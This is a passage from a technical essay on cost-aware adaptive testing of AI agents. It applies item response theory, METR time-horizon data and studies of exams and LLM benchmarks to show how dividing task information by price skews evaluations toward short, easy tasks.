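Making the task slightly harder lowers p at the rate p(1 − p). The term ln p therefore falls at the rate 1 − p, while ln(1 − p) rises at the rate p. Adding these to the cost term gives the slope of the log score as difficulty increases:

slope = p − (1 − p) − κ = 2p − 1 − κ

On very easy tasks, where p is close to 1, the slope is positive as long as κ is below 1, so a somewhat harder task scores better. On hard tasks it is negative, so an easier task scores better. The best task lies where the slope is zero:

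p* = (1 + κ) / 2

In the one-parameter model the log of the odds of success equals θ − b, so the difficulty of the best task lies below the agent's ability by

θ − b* = ln((1 + κ) / (1 − κ))

With κ = 0, this gives p* = 0.5, which matches the usual advice to pick tasks that the agent has an even chance of passing. With κ = 0.5, the best task is one that the agent passes 75% of the time, and its difficulty is ln 3, or about 1.1 units, below the agent's ability. That task gives 25% less information than one with a 50% pass rate but costs 42% less, so the evaluator gets 30% more information per dollar.

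| κ | Best success rate p* | Units below the agent's ability | Information per dollar, relative to a coin-flip task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.69 |

In the three-task example, difficulty rises by about 3.6 units between the $1 task and the $20 task, while the price rises 20-fold. The average κ is therefore 0.84, which gives a best success rate of 0.92, close to the winning task's 0.9.

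When κ is 1 or more, there is no optimum. The slope 2p − 1 − κ is negative for every p below 1, so an easier task always has a higher score. On a very easy task, the information is roughly equal to the chance of failure, which shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each further unit of ease, while the cost shrinks by a factor of e^κ. If κ is above 1, the cost falls faster than the information, and the score grows without limit as tasks get easier. If κ is exactly 1, the score levels off at four times the score of a task with a 50% chance of success.

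Below 1, adaptive testing still gives stronger agents harder tasks, because the best difficulty stays a fixed distance below the agent's ability. At 1 or above, the evaluator would start every agent on the easiest tasks in the bank.

### From human time to κ

No published study seems to report κ for agent tasks, but time horizons allow a rough estimate. Suppose that each doubling of task length lowers the agent's log-odds of success by s, and that cost grows as length^γ. One unit of difficulty then corresponds to 1/s doublings of length, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^γ. It follows that

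κ = γ · ln 2 / s

In METR's curve, s equals β · ln 2, so κ is γ/β. If cost grows faster with task length than the odds of failure do, a shorter task always gives more information per unit of cost.

An agent's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to find s. Its log-odds are ln 4 at the 80% horizon and zero at the 50% horizon, so

s = ln 4 / log₂(h₅₀ / h₈₀)

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) lists a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original task suite. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was 27 minutes. The two are 3.4 doublings apart, which makes s about 0.41.

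Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a second-hand figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for its 80% horizon. Together these put s at 0.59 or less, since a 50% horizon longer than 16 hours would mean a flatter curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

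METR's choice of statistical method also affects s. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that until March 2026 a penalty term in its fitting procedure made every curve slightly too flat. The Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction, so the table adds three estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR fitted with the corrected method and several alternatives. Some of the 80% horizons behind these estimates are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

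| Horizons used | h₅₀ / h₈₀ | s | κ if γ = 1 | κ if γ = 0.5 | p* if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 10.7 | 0.41 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 5.2 | at most 0.59 | at least 1.18 | at least 0.59 | at least 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected fit | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same slope for all models | 5.2 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
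| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in human times | 6.0 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The version with one slope for all models deserves some weight because it best predicted results on task families that METR left out of the fit. The adjustment for errors in human times matters because those errors flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The size of the adjustment is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from what happens when METR adds more noise to the data.

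If γ is 1, κ is above 1 in every row and there is no best task. If γ is 0.5, a best task exists, but it is still easy enough that the agent passes it between 80% and 93% of the time.

Those success rates can correspond to short tasks. With γ = 0.5 and the Opus 4.5 figures, the best task takes a person less than four minutes, although the agent's 50% horizon is nearly five hours. For Mythos Preview, the best task takes about three hours or less. The gap comes partly from Mythos Preview's longer horizon, but mostly from the flatness of the Opus 4.5 curve. On a flat curve, an evaluator has to use much shorter tasks to raise the agent's success rate to p*.

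The break-even point, where κ is 1, comes when γ equals β, which is between about 0.58 and 0.85 for the estimates in the table. The crude comparison of the two versions of OSWorld gave a γ of 0.6 to 1.2, so most but not all of that range is at or above break-even. These data are not enough to determine whether a best task exists, but they make it likely that an evaluator who selects by length and divides by cost will choose tasks much shorter than the agent's 50% horizon.

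κ can also be estimated from SWE-bench costs, without using human time. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the benchmark's hard tasks cost 1.69 times as much as its middling ones. If typical pass rates were about 15% on the hard tasks and 50% on the middling ones, the two groups would differ by 1.7 units of difficulty and κ would be about 0.3. Information per unit of cost would then be highest at a success rate of 65%, which favours easy tasks much less than the estimate based on human time.

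One likely reason is that SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so much of the difference in their difficulty has little to do with length or cost. The pass rates are guesses, but κ stays between about 0.2 and 0.4 for typical hard-group rates from 5% to 20%. The strong lean toward cheap, easy tasks therefore applies to banks like METR's, which mix tasks that take minutes with tasks that take many hours.

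### What stops the slide towards easy tasks

**A fixed cost per attempt.** The formula for cost lets the price of an ever easier task fall towards zero, and real prices don't do that. Every attempt has to load the instructions and start up a working environment, however trivial the task. If v is the share of a task's price that varies with difficulty, the condition for the best task becomes

p* = (1 + κv) / 2

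As tasks get easier, v shrinks towards zero, so there is always a best task, even if κ is above 1. For example, when κ = 1.2, the best success rate is about 84% if the fixed cost is a tenth of the variable cost of a task with a 50% success rate, and about 95% if it is a hundredth.

Human timings also include a fixed overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people attempting tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit took 25% to 75% of the time. A five-minute task may therefore contain only a minute or two of real work.

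Counting only tokens also leaves out the staff time that some attempts require. At METR, for instance, several people review each run that automatic or manual checks flag for possible cheating. Adding a typical review cost to every attempt would remove some of the advantage of very cheap tasks. But long runs may take longer to review, so not all of this cost is fixed.

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures are weak evidence of ability. One of METR's alternative models allows for this by capping the chance of success at 99.5%. In that model, most failures on very easy tasks are accidents, so the information a task gives about ability shrinks by a factor of e² for each unit decrease in difficulty, instead of e.

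A best task therefore exists for any κ below 2. But the cap takes effect only when tasks are very easy. By the same kind of calculation as above, the best task has a success rate of about 98% for κ = 1.18 and 99% for κ = 1.71.

These failures also distort the estimate of κ. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. With γ = 1, these horizons would lower κ from 1.68 to slightly under 1.1.

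Tasks of similar length can vary in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate is near 50%, even though it either always succeeds or always fails on most of these tasks. A curve fitted to all the tasks is flatter than the curve for a single task because it averages steep curves in different positions.

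If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the pooled slope is about three quarters of the slope for a single task, by a standard approximation. Using the steeper single-task slope would lower κ from 1.71 to 1.28 with the Opus 4.5 figures, and the minimum for Mythos Preview from 1.18 to 0.89, again with γ = 1.

The pooled slope is correct if the evaluator knows only how long each task takes humans. If she has estimated each task's difficulty from earlier agents' results, the steeper slope applies, and she can also look for tasks that are cheap for their difficulty. A short puzzle that costs $1 and gives the agent an even chance supplies 0.25 units of information per dollar, more than any task in the three-task example. The rule favours low cost, and it leads to easy tasks only because cheap tasks are usually easy.

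**Differences in discrimination.** Because information grows with the square of discrimination, a task with a = 2 is worth buying at up to four times the price of a task with a = 1 that gives the agent the same chance of success. If every task in the bank has discrimination a, the best success rate becomes

p* = (1 + κ/a) / 2

With κ = 1.2, no task is best when a is 1, but when a is 2 the best task is one the agent passes 80% of the time.

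Krumdick and colleagues found that information can outweigh price. Several sets of very cheap questions, including one on common sense, were not among those their cost-aware rule used most, apparently because the answers revealed too little about the models. Such a rule could likewise select an expensive agent task if the task separated strong agents from weak ones unusually well.

METR's curves don't show whether long tasks do this, because each slope is fitted to an agent rather than to a task. METR lists task-specific discrimination among the reasonable changes it has not yet tried. Estimating it for long tasks would take many attempts by agents of different abilities, which an evaluator on a small budget is trying to avoid.

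## What happens to tests that are built this way?

Exam designers faced this trade-off long before anyone evaluated AI agents. In an adaptive exam, hard questions tend to take longer to answer. Always choosing the most informative question therefore gives able people a slow exam, because the most informative questions for them are hard. Researchers tried to fix this by dividing each question's information by the time it takes to answer. This is the evaluator's rule with minutes in place of dollars. Their results show how the rule changes which questions are chosen.

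### Exams for people

Fan, Wang, Chang and Douglas (2012), in *Utilizing Response Time Distributions for Item Selection in CAT*, proposed asking the question with the highest information per unit of time. To predict how long a person would take on each question, they used a lognormal model, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution:

ln(time) = q − v + noise

Here q measures how time-consuming the question is, and v measures how fast the person works. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the expected response time is

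E(time) = e^(q − v + σ²/2)

The exam software divides each question's information by this expected time. After each answer, it updates its estimates of the person's speed and ability.

Cheng, Diao and Behrens (2016) point out in *A simplified version of the maximum information per time unit method* that a person's speed does not affect which question comes next. Speed multiplies every expected time by the same factor, e^(−v), so the ranking of the questions stays the same. The same argument supports using earlier models' average token counts for a new agent, provided that the new agent's token use differs from the average by the same factor on every task. If one agent persists on hard tasks and another gives up early, their token counts rank the tasks differently, and the average can give the wrong ranking for a new agent.

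In simulated exams, Fan and colleagues' rule cut response time by about a third with little loss of precision, but it used the question bank much less evenly. Choe (2014), in *Controlling item exposure for response time-informed item selection in computerized adaptive testing*, calls the result extremely skewed. Exam boards dislike this because questions that appear often are likely to leak. Agent evaluators have a similar worry about tasks that end up in training data. Uneven use also matters to them because a task they never run gives no direct evidence about the kind of work it represents.

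These simulations could not show much bias toward easy questions, because Fan and colleagues assumed that difficulty and time had a correlation of either 0 or 0.25, and that discrimination was unrelated to both. When the correlation is that weak, a hard question is almost as likely to be quick as an easy one, so the software can save time without making the exam much easier.

Most studies of real exams find that harder questions tend to take longer, but some find the opposite. Cheng and colleagues suspect that some of these opposite findings come from adaptive exams, where only able people see the hard questions. Cost records from adaptive tests of agents could be misleading in the same way, because most of the cost data for hard tasks would come from the strongest agents.

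Cheng and colleagues used a real bank of 595 pre-algebra questions from a college placement test. Average response times for the questions ranged from 23 seconds to 9 minutes. Difficulty and time correlated at 0.564, more than twice the highest value in the earlier simulations. More discriminating questions also tended to be harder (a correlation of 0.350) and slower (0.205). But difficulty accounted for only about a third of the variation in log time, so the bank contained quick hard questions as well as slow easy ones.

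They also simplified the rule. Instead of fitting a model of response times, they divided a question's information by the average logarithm of its past response times:

score = information / mean(ln time)

They then simulated 5,000 people taking exams of 20 or 40 questions, with and without the time discount, under each of three IRT models. The three-parameter model adds a chance of guessing correctly to the two-parameter model. For the one-parameter model, they gave every question the same discrimination but kept its difficulty and response time. In the table, each arrow runs from the result of choosing questions by information alone to the result with the time discount.

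| IRT model | Questions | Minutes | Time saved | Mean squared error of ability | Share of bank never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 20 | 37.6 → 17.1 | 54% | 0.076 → 0.075 | 6.4% → 78.2% |
| One-parameter | 40 | 75.7 → 40.6 | 46% | 0.038 → 0.039 | 0.5% → 59.8% |
| Two-parameter | 20 | 34.5 → 29.8 | 14% | 0.025 → 0.025 | 73.4% → 73.9% |
| Two-parameter | 40 | 73.0 → 64.1 | 12% | 0.015 → 0.015 | 52.9% → 54.8% |
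| Three-parameter | 20 | 37.8 → 33.3 | 12% | 0.033 → 0.032 | 73.9% → 74.1% |
| Three-parameter | 40 | 79.2 → 70.0 | 12% | 0.019 → 0.020 | 54.3% → 53.9% |

Precision hardly changed in any row. The large changes in both time and use of the bank came under the one-parameter model, where all questions discriminate equally well. A question's information then depends only on the person's chance of answering it correctly, and a question with a 30% or 70% chance still gives 84% of the maximum. In a bank of 595, many questions come close to the maximum for any one person, so the software chooses between them by response time. In the 20-question exams, about 35 questions were each given to more than a fifth of the test takers, compared with none when the software chose by information alone.

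Under the other two models, discrimination outweighs time. Discrimination ranged from 0.27 to 2.88 in this bank, and information grows with its square, so the best questions could give over 100 times as much information as the worst. The software kept choosing the same highly discriminating questions with or without the time discount. In the 20-question exams under the three-parameter model, the correlation between how often each question appeared with and without the discount was 0.95. Almost three quarters of the bank already went unused without the discount, so adding it could do little further harm.

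Fan and colleagues found a much worse effect on the bank, even though they also used a three-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because their own discriminating questions were slower, so the time discount partly cancelled the appeal of those questions. The weaker discount is probably at least as important. Between the quickest and the slowest question, time rises by a factor of 23, but its logarithm (in seconds) only doubles, from about 3.1 to 6.3.

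Dividing information by the logarithm of time, rather than by time itself, can reverse a ranking. Suppose one question gives 0.25 units of information and takes 300 seconds, while another gives 0.15 units and takes 60 seconds. The quick question gives three times as much information per minute. But if the software divides by the natural logarithm of the seconds, the slow question ranks higher, with a score of 0.044 against 0.037.

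The slope calculation for κ, the rate at which cost rises with difficulty, shows how much gentler this discount is. If time grows as e^(κb) and the score divides by its logarithm, the slope of the log score becomes

slope = 2p − 1 − κ / ln(time)

The average of ln(time) in this bank was 4.77, so for a typical question the discount is only about a fifth as strong as full division. A κ of 1.2 would then act like a κ of 0.25, and the best question would be one the person gets right about 63% of the time, whereas with full division there is no best question at κ = 1.2.

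The strength of the logarithmic discount also depends on the unit of time. In milliseconds, the logarithm rises by only about 30% from the quickest question to the slowest. In minutes, the logarithm of 23 seconds is negative, so the rule no longer works. An agent evaluator would have the same problem if she took the logarithm of a 50-cent task's price in dollars. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that there are many arbitrary ways to discount for time, and recommend further study of a version that divides by the average time rather than its logarithm.

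In the one-parameter results, the error stayed the same with the number of questions fixed, so the software must mostly have picked quick questions of suitable difficulty. If it had picked questions far too easy for the test takers, each would have given less information and the error would have risen. The software could find suitable questions because the bank was large and it discounted slow questions only mildly. The evaluator has less reason to expect the same result, because her agent tasks differ in price by a factor of 50 and she divides by the full price.

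Much of the time saved came from giving the same quick questions to many people. Cheng and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the five best questions at each step, under the one-parameter model. In the 40-question exams, this cut the unused share of the question bank from 59.8% to 5.9%, but reduced the time saved from 46% to 9%. The 20-question exams still saved 38% of the time, and the unused share fell from 78.2% to 33.9%.

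Choe reports that Fan and colleagues' own remedy, which reserves the most discriminating questions for late in the exam, balanced the use of the bank but lost some of the time saved and increased the error. He got better results by changing the discount itself, shifting the expected response times by a constant before dividing. Choe, Kern and Chang (2018), in *Optimizing the Use of Response Times for Item Selection*, added a second setting that controls how strongly time counts. In simulations that included a real bank of 500 questions, they found that suitable settings reduced both testing time and the overlap between different people's tests. Suitable settings depend on the bank, so a tester finds them by simulating many exams first.

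The rule is slightly different for pass/fail exams. *Utilizing response times in computerized classification testing* (Sie, Finkelman and colleagues, 2015) maximises information per unit of time at the pass mark, because the exam only has to establish whether a person is above or below it. If harder questions take longer, the earlier formula implies that the best questions are somewhat easier than the pass mark, whatever the person's ability.

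A time discount generally seems to do little harm to precision. The US Law School Admission Council (LSAC) compared four strategies for using response times and also found that they differed in testing time but not much in precision. But Cheng and colleagues' simulations generated answers with the same kind of model that the software used to score them, with a single ability behind every answer, so they couldn't have shown whether the neglected questions measured something else.

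### Short questions for language models

Krumdick and colleagues tested the rule on real answers instead of simulated ones. They collected the responses of 65 language models to 109,564 questions in 163 sets, ranging from world religions to algebra. They fitted their IRT model to the responses of 55 language models and treated the other ten as new, then repeated this with 20 random splits. For each new language model, the software chose questions from some of the sets and predicted its scores on others. The IRT model included one general ability and several narrower ones, so it could partly account for a language model being unusually good at mathematics, for example.

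Choosing at random took almost 400,000 tokens to reach an average error of 7 percentage points. Choosing by information took 141,000, about 65% fewer, and adding the cost discount cut that to 22,000, a further reduction of about 84%.

Krumdick and colleagues also looked at which question sets the software used most when it chose 64 questions. Without the cost discount, it often chose intermediate algebra problems from the MATH collection and questions from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic on facts in a paragraph. Both sets are fairly expensive, and with the discount, neither was among the ten most used.

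Questions that use fewer tokens replaced them. The software chose many more questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and from the miscellaneous section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The MMLU questions average 120 tokens each, including the answer, and Krumdick and colleagues think the software chose them so often mainly because they use so few tokens. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, also became one of the most-used sets. Questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, became less common but did not disappear.

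The discount clearly shifted the test from algebra and numerical reading toward finding and recognising answers. These results show that the test favoured questions that cost less to run, but not that those questions were easier. SQuAD, for instance, was among the sets on which the models' scores were hardest to predict.

Predictions in one subject could easily get worse without much change in the average error. Suppose seven of 112 predicted question sets are mathematics, and dropping algebra doubles the error on those seven from 7 to 14 percentage points. The average error over all the sets would rise by only 0.44 points. Krumdick and colleagues do break the error down by question set, but only for selection without the cost discount. Their results therefore can't show whether dropping the algebra questions made predictions in mathematics worse.

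These short questions are also far from agent work. Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, from the main data because of their cost and extra settings. They found no significant loss of accuracy in a small check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 question sets, with several limits on reasoning. They chose questions for that check by information alone, so it did not test the cost discount on a model whose token use can vary greatly between questions.

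### From single answers to long agent tasks

Many safety benchmarks consist of single prompts, which makes them a useful comparison. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six of them. The prompts include harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into unsafe behaviour, and multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. The software always chose the most informative prompt, regardless of cost. The researchers then compared the resulting ranking of ten new models with the ranking from the full benchmark.

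On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six well-chosen prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 prompts, the advantage shrank to 0.94 compared with 0.93, because the benchmark has few highly discriminating prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues convert these reductions into savings by assuming that cost is proportional to the number of prompts. They don't report a cost for each prompt, so we can't tell from their results how much costs vary. But there is little reason to include price in the rule for short multiple-choice questions, because they cost so little to run. Running two of the benchmarks on 29 models cost about $100 for some 370,000 answers, or roughly 0.03 cents per answer. Even if one question cost ten times as much as another, the difference would be a fraction of a cent. In the evaluator's bank, by contrast, an eight-hour agent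 task costs $24.50 more than a five-minute one.

But selecting questions by how informative they are can distort a test even when price plays no part. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions, a random sample of about 556 reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark. Adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 when the researchers stopped it after more than 3,000 questions, while random selection reached 0.97 with the same number.

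When Spagliardi and colleagues used all the questions, the IRT scores ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary safety scores did. The problem must therefore have come from selecting the most informative questions, which ranked the models differently from the full benchmark. A fixed selection of the same number of questions, drawn evenly from four bands of difficulty, reached 0.91, so a lack of variety in difficulty was probably part of the cause.

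The studies of agent task selection described earlier choose tasks by information alone or by past pass rate. None of them measured how dividing information by cost changes the length or difficulty of the chosen tasks. The experiments with short questions can't show this for long agent tasks, so the size of the skew in a bank of such tasks remains uncertain.

Filtering can also remove long tasks before anyone considers their cost. Krumdick and colleagues remove questions that earlier models all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, because these cause problems when fitting an IRT model. For those questions, they predict that a new model will get the same result as the earlier ones. In a bank of agent tasks, the same step would remove every task that no agent has solved yet. These are likely to include the longest tasks, and a stronger agent might solve some of them.

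A calculation shows roughly how large the skew could be. Suppose the evaluator's 200 tasks form five groups of 40, and each group takes people about three times as long as the one before. Each step up in length lowers the agent's log-odds of success by 1, which is close to what METR found when it fitted a single slope to all models. The agent's 50% horizon is 2.6 hours, and every task has a discrimination of 1. For simplicity, assume the evaluator already has a good idea of the agent's ability, so her ranking of the tasks stays fixed.

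| Human time | Price per attempt | Chance of success | Information per dollar | Chosen with $100 | Chosen with $500 | Chosen with $100, ignoring price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.50 | 0.95 | 0.090 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| 16 minutes | $1.30 | 0.88 | 0.081 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 49 minutes | $3.50 | 0.73 | 0.056 | 8 | 40 | 1 |
| 2.6 hours | $9.40 | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 8 hours | $25.00 | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

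With $100, she runs 88 tasks, each of which takes a person an hour or less. The median task takes 16 minutes, about a tenth of the agent's horizon. If she ignored price and always chose the most informative task she could afford, she would run ten 2.6-hour tasks and spend the last $6 on four shorter ones. The standard error would be 0.59, compared with 0.36 for the 88 tasks. Both figures again assume that short and long tasks measure the same ability.

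If her budget grows, she adds longer tasks only after she has run all the shorter ones. With $500, she runs three quarters of the bank but no eight-hour tasks. She would have to spend $588 before reaching the first one.

Better discrimination on the eight-hour tasks wouldn't change this if their difficulty stayed the same. A task one unit above the agent's ability can give at most 0.44 units of information, however well it discriminates. At $25 per task, that is 0.018 units per dollar, less than the 0.027 she gets from the 2.6-hour tasks.

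The test also almost stops adapting to the agent. If the agent's horizon were 49 minutes or eight hours instead of 2.6 hours, the five groups would still rank the same by information per dollar, and $100 would buy the same 88 tasks. Most of those tasks are so easy for the agent with the eight-hour horizon that the standard error rises from 0.36 to 0.55.

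## When does the skew make the result wrong?

With $100, the evaluator in the last example runs 88 tasks, none longer than an hour. Her test doesn't represent the bank, but under certain conditions it still gives a fair estimate of the agent's ability.

### Why the choice of tasks may not matter

The defence of her rule has three premises. A single ability governs success on every task. She knows each task's difficulty and discrimination. And she chooses tasks using only those parameters, prices she already knows and the results so far. The probability of what she records in each round is then a product of two factors:

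P(she picks this task | earlier results, parameters, prices) × P(this result | θ, this task)

To estimate θ, she finds the value that makes her whole record most probable. The first factor is the same for every value of θ, because her rule uses only results she already has, not the agent's true ability. That factor therefore cancels when she compares values, and she gets the same estimate as if a colleague had given her those 88 tasks on a fixed list. Statisticians call this kind of selection ignorable.

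If all three premises hold, the choice of tasks affects only the precision of the estimate. Low precision can still bias the estimate if the evaluator starts from an assumption about the agent's ability, such as a standard normal distribution. For an agent two units above average, the estimate is about 0.2 units too low on average with a standard error of 0.36, and about 0.5 units too low with a standard error of 0.55. Adding tasks of any kind shrinks this error, which isn't true of the errors described next.

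### Reporting a pass rate

The argument holds for estimates of θ, but many benchmarks report the share of tasks passed. In the example bank, an agent with a 2.6-hour horizon would pass 67% of all 200 tasks. It would pass about 90% of the tasks in the $100 test and 78% of those in the $500 test. If the evaluator ignored price and spent $100 on the most informative tasks, the agent would pass 61%. A correct IRT analysis would estimate about the same ability from each of these tests.

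Adaptive testing can also remove most of the differences between agents' pass rates. If cost rises with difficulty at the rate κ = 0.5 and the task bank is large, a strong agent and a weak one both pass about 75% of the tasks they are given, even though those tasks are very different.

In one simulation from *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026), eight security products faced six kinds of attack, but a third of the product–attack pairs were missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order and moved one product from third place to first. The two-parameter IRT model recovered the true order.

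However, Kang generated the results from that same model and gave each tested pair 500 trials. The simulation therefore shows that IRT can correct for uneven tests when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful. Agent evaluators rarely have that many results and can't take the assumptions for granted.

### A separate skill for long tasks

Suppose agents A and B both pass 90% of short tasks, but A passes 40% of long tasks and B only 10%. Perhaps A keeps track of its plan over hundreds of steps and B loses it. Earlier agents with the same record on short tasks passed 25% of the long ones, so a statistical model that gives each agent a single ability score predicts 25% for both, which is 15 percentage points too low for A and 15 too high for B.

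Running more short tasks narrows the standard error around the same wrong prediction, which only makes the evaluator more confident in it. Giving A and B twenty attempts each at long tasks would probably reveal the difference, since A would pass about eight and B about two, but at $25 per attempt this would cost $1,000.

How much this matters depends on how closely the two skills go together across agents. Suppose each skill has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is r. If the evaluator measures short-task skill with standard error s, the variance that remains in her estimate of long-task skill is

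1 − r² / (1 + s²)

The table applies this to the $100 test, where s is 0.36, and to a test with unlimited short tasks, where s is zero. The errors are the square roots of the remaining variance.

| Correlation r between the skills | Error in long-task skill after 88 short tasks | After unlimited short tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

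Ten 2.6-hour tasks cost $94 and would leave an error of 0.53, whatever the correlation r. If r is above 0.9, the 88 short tasks are the better purchase even for someone who cares only about long tasks. If r is below about 0.85, no number of short tasks can match the ten long ones. The rule can therefore be defended only if the correlation is very high.

### Can cheap tasks stand in for costly ones?

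A single factor dominated the short questions that Krumdick and colleagues studied, which is encouraging, but the same may not hold for agent tasks. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by predicting 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks from 100 short questions per benchmark. Three of the benchmarks involve software repair or test writing, and the fourth, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools.

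Song and colleagues selected from nearly 60,000 questions in 19 existing sets. They left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose questions and fit the prediction, and then predicted the missing model's score. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the average rank correlation was 0.81. Predicting scores equally well from a random sample of the agent tasks themselves would have cost roughly 100 times as much.

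The results were less impressive on SWE-bench Verified. The average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67 and the method put 79% of pairs in the right order. This combination suggests that the models' scores were close together. All 14 models also used the same scaffold, so the study couldn't show whether the predictions would hold with a different scaffold.

About two thirds of the questions that the method chose to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified test image understanding, and only seven involve writing code, although the benchmark is text-only bug fixing. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already handle the coding questions, so those questions don't distinguish between the models. That makes sense for predicting the score of the next similar model. But a developer who improved a model's coding without improving its vision would probably see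 little change in the predicted score.

Ndzomga tested how well a subset of agent tasks reproduces the results of the full benchmark. He compared several ways of choosing the subset on eight benchmarks, under conditions that included new agents, new scaffolds and the passage of time. With the best method for each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The accuracy of the predicted scores, measured by R², fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54.

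Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates these figures. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.91 and the R² values were 0.46 to 0.74. The R² of 0.54 also came from random splits of the agents. A fifth of a benchmark's agents could be only two or three, so part of the drop may be noise. When the test agents used a scaffold absent from the training data, the best methods reached an R² of 0.65.

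A ranking of agents can be correct even when the predicted scores are wrong, because some errors affect all agents alike. If a new scaffold raises every agent's score by ten points, predictions from older data are ten points too low, but the order stays the same.

The rank correlations are also high because the subset is part of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench, Ndzomga's filter kept 21 of 50 tasks. Even if results on different tasks were uncorrelated, scores on a subset of that size would correlate at about √(21/50), or 0.65, with full scores. The correlation would be higher for tasks of middle difficulty, because their results vary most between agents.

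Easy tasks did surprisingly well in this study. Across all conditions, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for the middle-difficulty tasks, 0.89 for the same number of the easiest tasks, and 0.64 for the hardest. But on half of the benchmarks, the middle-difficulty filter chose nearly the same tasks as the easiest set, because most of the other tasks were harder. On USACO, where the two selections overlapped by only 14%, the correlation was 0.94 for the middle-difficulty tasks and 0.86 for the easiest.

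Agreement with the full score is also a lenient check on a test that leaves out hard tasks. Removing a task that no current agent passes doesn't change the ranking, but that task may matter a great deal for the next generation of agents. Ndzomga also didn't test what happens when an evaluator drops tasks because of their price.

A single pass or fail is so noisy that results on different tasks normally correlate weakly across agents, even when one ability explains everything. The low correlations he reports are therefore not strong evidence against a single ability. They averaged 0.03 on the least consistent benchmark (Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing) and 0.30 on the most consistent (Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work).

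Suppose agents' abilities follow a standard normal distribution and two tasks both have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The chance of success then has a variance of about 0.043 across agents, while a single result has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between results on the two tasks is 0.043 / 0.25, or 0.17. It falls to 0.09 if the difficulties are −2 and 2, and rises to 0.39 if the difficulties stay at 0 but both discriminations are 2.

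Adding up many results removes most of this noise. If single tasks correlate at c, two separate tests of n such tasks correlate at

n·c / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

With c = 0.17 and 20 tasks in each test, this is 0.80. Even with c = 0.03, it reaches 0.90 for tests of 300 tasks, the size of Online Mind2Web.

Low correlations between single tasks therefore don't refute a common ability, but they don't support one either. An evaluator can learn more by correlating agents' total scores on short tasks with their total scores on long tasks, and then correcting for noise:

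r = observed correlation / √(reliability of short total × reliability of long total)

Reliability here means the correlation between two equivalent tests, as in the previous formula. If the totals correlate at 0.6 and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, r is about 0.80. In the example bank, no number of short tasks can match ten long ones when r is that low.

### Parameters from a handful of runs

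The evaluator's second premise was that she knows each task's difficulty and discrimination. In practice she estimates them from earlier agents' results, which are often few. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this problem for a benchmark with 24 models, which provides only 24 pass-or-fail results for estimating each item's two parameters. The estimates can be noisy, especially those of discrimination.

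This problem is worse for long tasks, because fewer agents have attempted them and most of those agents have failed. If 24 agents of known ability each have an even chance of passing a task with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.4. With five agents that each have a 10% chance, it is about 1.5. In the example bank, an error of 1.5 would mean mistaking an eight-hour task for one of an hour and a half.

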